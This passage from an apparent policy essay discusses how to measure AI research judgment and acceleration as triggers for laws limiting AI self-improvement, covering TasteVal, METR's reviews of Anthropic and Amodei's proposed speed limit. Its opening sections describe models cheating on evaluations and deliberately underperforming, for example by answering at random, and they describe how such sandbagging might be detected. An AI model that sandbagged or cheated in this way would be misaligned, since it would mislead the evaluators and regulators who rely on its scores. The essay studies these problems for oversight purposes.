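### Training for the test and underperforming on purpose

Keeping the tasks secret makes it hard to train for TasteVal, but an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the tasks there. Jaffe and Sherburn also check each run for cheating. An agent running on Opus 5.5 audits the submissions, and people confirm anything it flags. It flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. Among the invalid submissions from all models, the most common violation was training on the validation set. A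 trigger would need an auditor that wasn't one of the models under test.

A laboratory that wanted to avoid a trigger could also test its model under conditions that lower its score. Opus 5.0 scored below the expert baseline at its lowest reasoning setting and above it at its highest, so the rule would have to specify the highest setting and a minimum budget. Even the published scores may be too low. Jaffe and Sherburn think spending as much on a model as on an expert could improve its results substantially.

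Deliberate underperformance by the model itself is harder to rule out. On TASTE, a model could hide good judgment by answering at random, and it would score about the same as most other models. TasteVal leaves more evidence, because the model has to propose dozens of experiments and react to their results. A reviewer could notice if the model kept abandoning promising ideas without a reason.

METR tried to detect this kind of underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Both methods depend on the laboratory's cooperation, and METR expected that extending them to more capable models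 would take considerable work.

### What laboratories measure internally

AI companies have evidence about real research that no public benchmark provides. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

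Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. More than 90 percent of the measured work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it entirely by itself.

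This index reflects real research much better than a benchmark does, but it measures delegation rather than skill. A laboratory in a hurry might let a model with mediocre judgment make decisions that a cautious laboratory would withhold from a better model. The total also combines coding with judgment, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without choosing any research questions. Publishing separate figures for choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results would make the index much more useful for setting a judgment threshold. Outsiders would still have to check the ratings, because Claude both collected the evidence and graded it.

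Anthropic also has a direct measure of judgment, the comparison of next steps in *When AI builds itself*. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test covers only researchers' mistakes, so it can't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. A trigger could still use the rate of improvement if Anthropic kept the decisions equally difficult and let an outsider choose them.

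Staff surveys are weaker evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. METR found several problems with this survey. The lowest option was "less than 50 percent" within three months, which covers anything from a negligible risk to a nearly even chance. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it was meant to help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold.

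METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied mainly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It recommended larger and more neutral surveys, along with measures that could give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on different parts of research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed

METR later spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews to examine the company's pace of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

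The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

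A trigger needs a statistical rule as well as a level. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, and the interval includes 2. A rule requiring the lower end of the interval to reach 2 would not have fired, while a precautionary rule using the upper end would have fired easily.

People reached different conclusions from similar evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said it was plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of 2 overall, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk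 from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR published its review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. If TasteVal's trend held over that period, the compute multiplier rose about 2.4-fold. An outside review that takes this long can correct earlier claims, but it can give early warning only if the threshold is well below the dangerous level.

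Outsiders also can't fully check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a laboratory improves its models. But the public then has to trust METR, which didn't have access to the unreleased models and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. Benchmark scores have the advantage that a company can publish them without revealing how it trained the model.

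The assessment provides little evidence about judgment in any case. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas, which is a benefit of faster coding. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. Both could be true, because in the 100-day project where coding takes 30 days, coding 12 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.4 times as fast.

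An acceleration measure and a judgment test could therefore complement each other. If research sped up while judgment scores stayed flat, faster coding would be a likely explanation, and the speed-up might soon level off. If judgment scores rose too, there would be more reason to expect the speed-up to continue.

### What a law might use as a trigger

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that METR's findings make it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Any law restricting it would need a definition.

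Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an early outline for such a law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026. It proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development.

The speed limit is the part of the proposal closest to a research-automation trigger. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, a laboratory would have to wait before using a "significantly more capable" frontier model to improve the next one. The principle on pacing would also use capability thresholds to block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security hadn't improved to match. Government testers or licensed third parties could block a model's training or release. None of the five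 principles, as Parekh summarises them, calls for a test of research judgment. The wait depends on the model's capability and intended use, not on evidence that it can choose or design research well.

A wait that applies to every major new model doesn't need an accurate measure of judgment, and a laboratory can't avoid it by making the model do badly on one test. It would also apply to a model that sped up research mainly through better coding. The drawback is that it would treat a model with excellent research judgment the same as one that was better only at other things.

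Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). During those 14 days, the company won't use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wait inadequate. On TasteVal's current trend, the compute multiplier grows by only about 11 percent in 14 days, so the wait is also short compared with the pace of improvement. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

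A judgment test could help to define "significantly more capable". Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids the question of how good the human experts were. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared two versions of Opus 5.0 this way on six tasks, the result was accurate to within a factor of about 1.6. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. Opus 5.5's multiplier is 1.8 times that of Opus 5.0, a statistically significant difference, but the 1.3-fold difference between Opus 5.0 and Fable 5.1 is too small to detect with this precision.

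A law that used this definition would also have to specify which older model to compare against. If each new model were compared with the one before it, a laboratory could release five in a row, each 1.3 times as good as the last, and achieve a 3.7-fold improvement without a waiting period. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period would prevent this.
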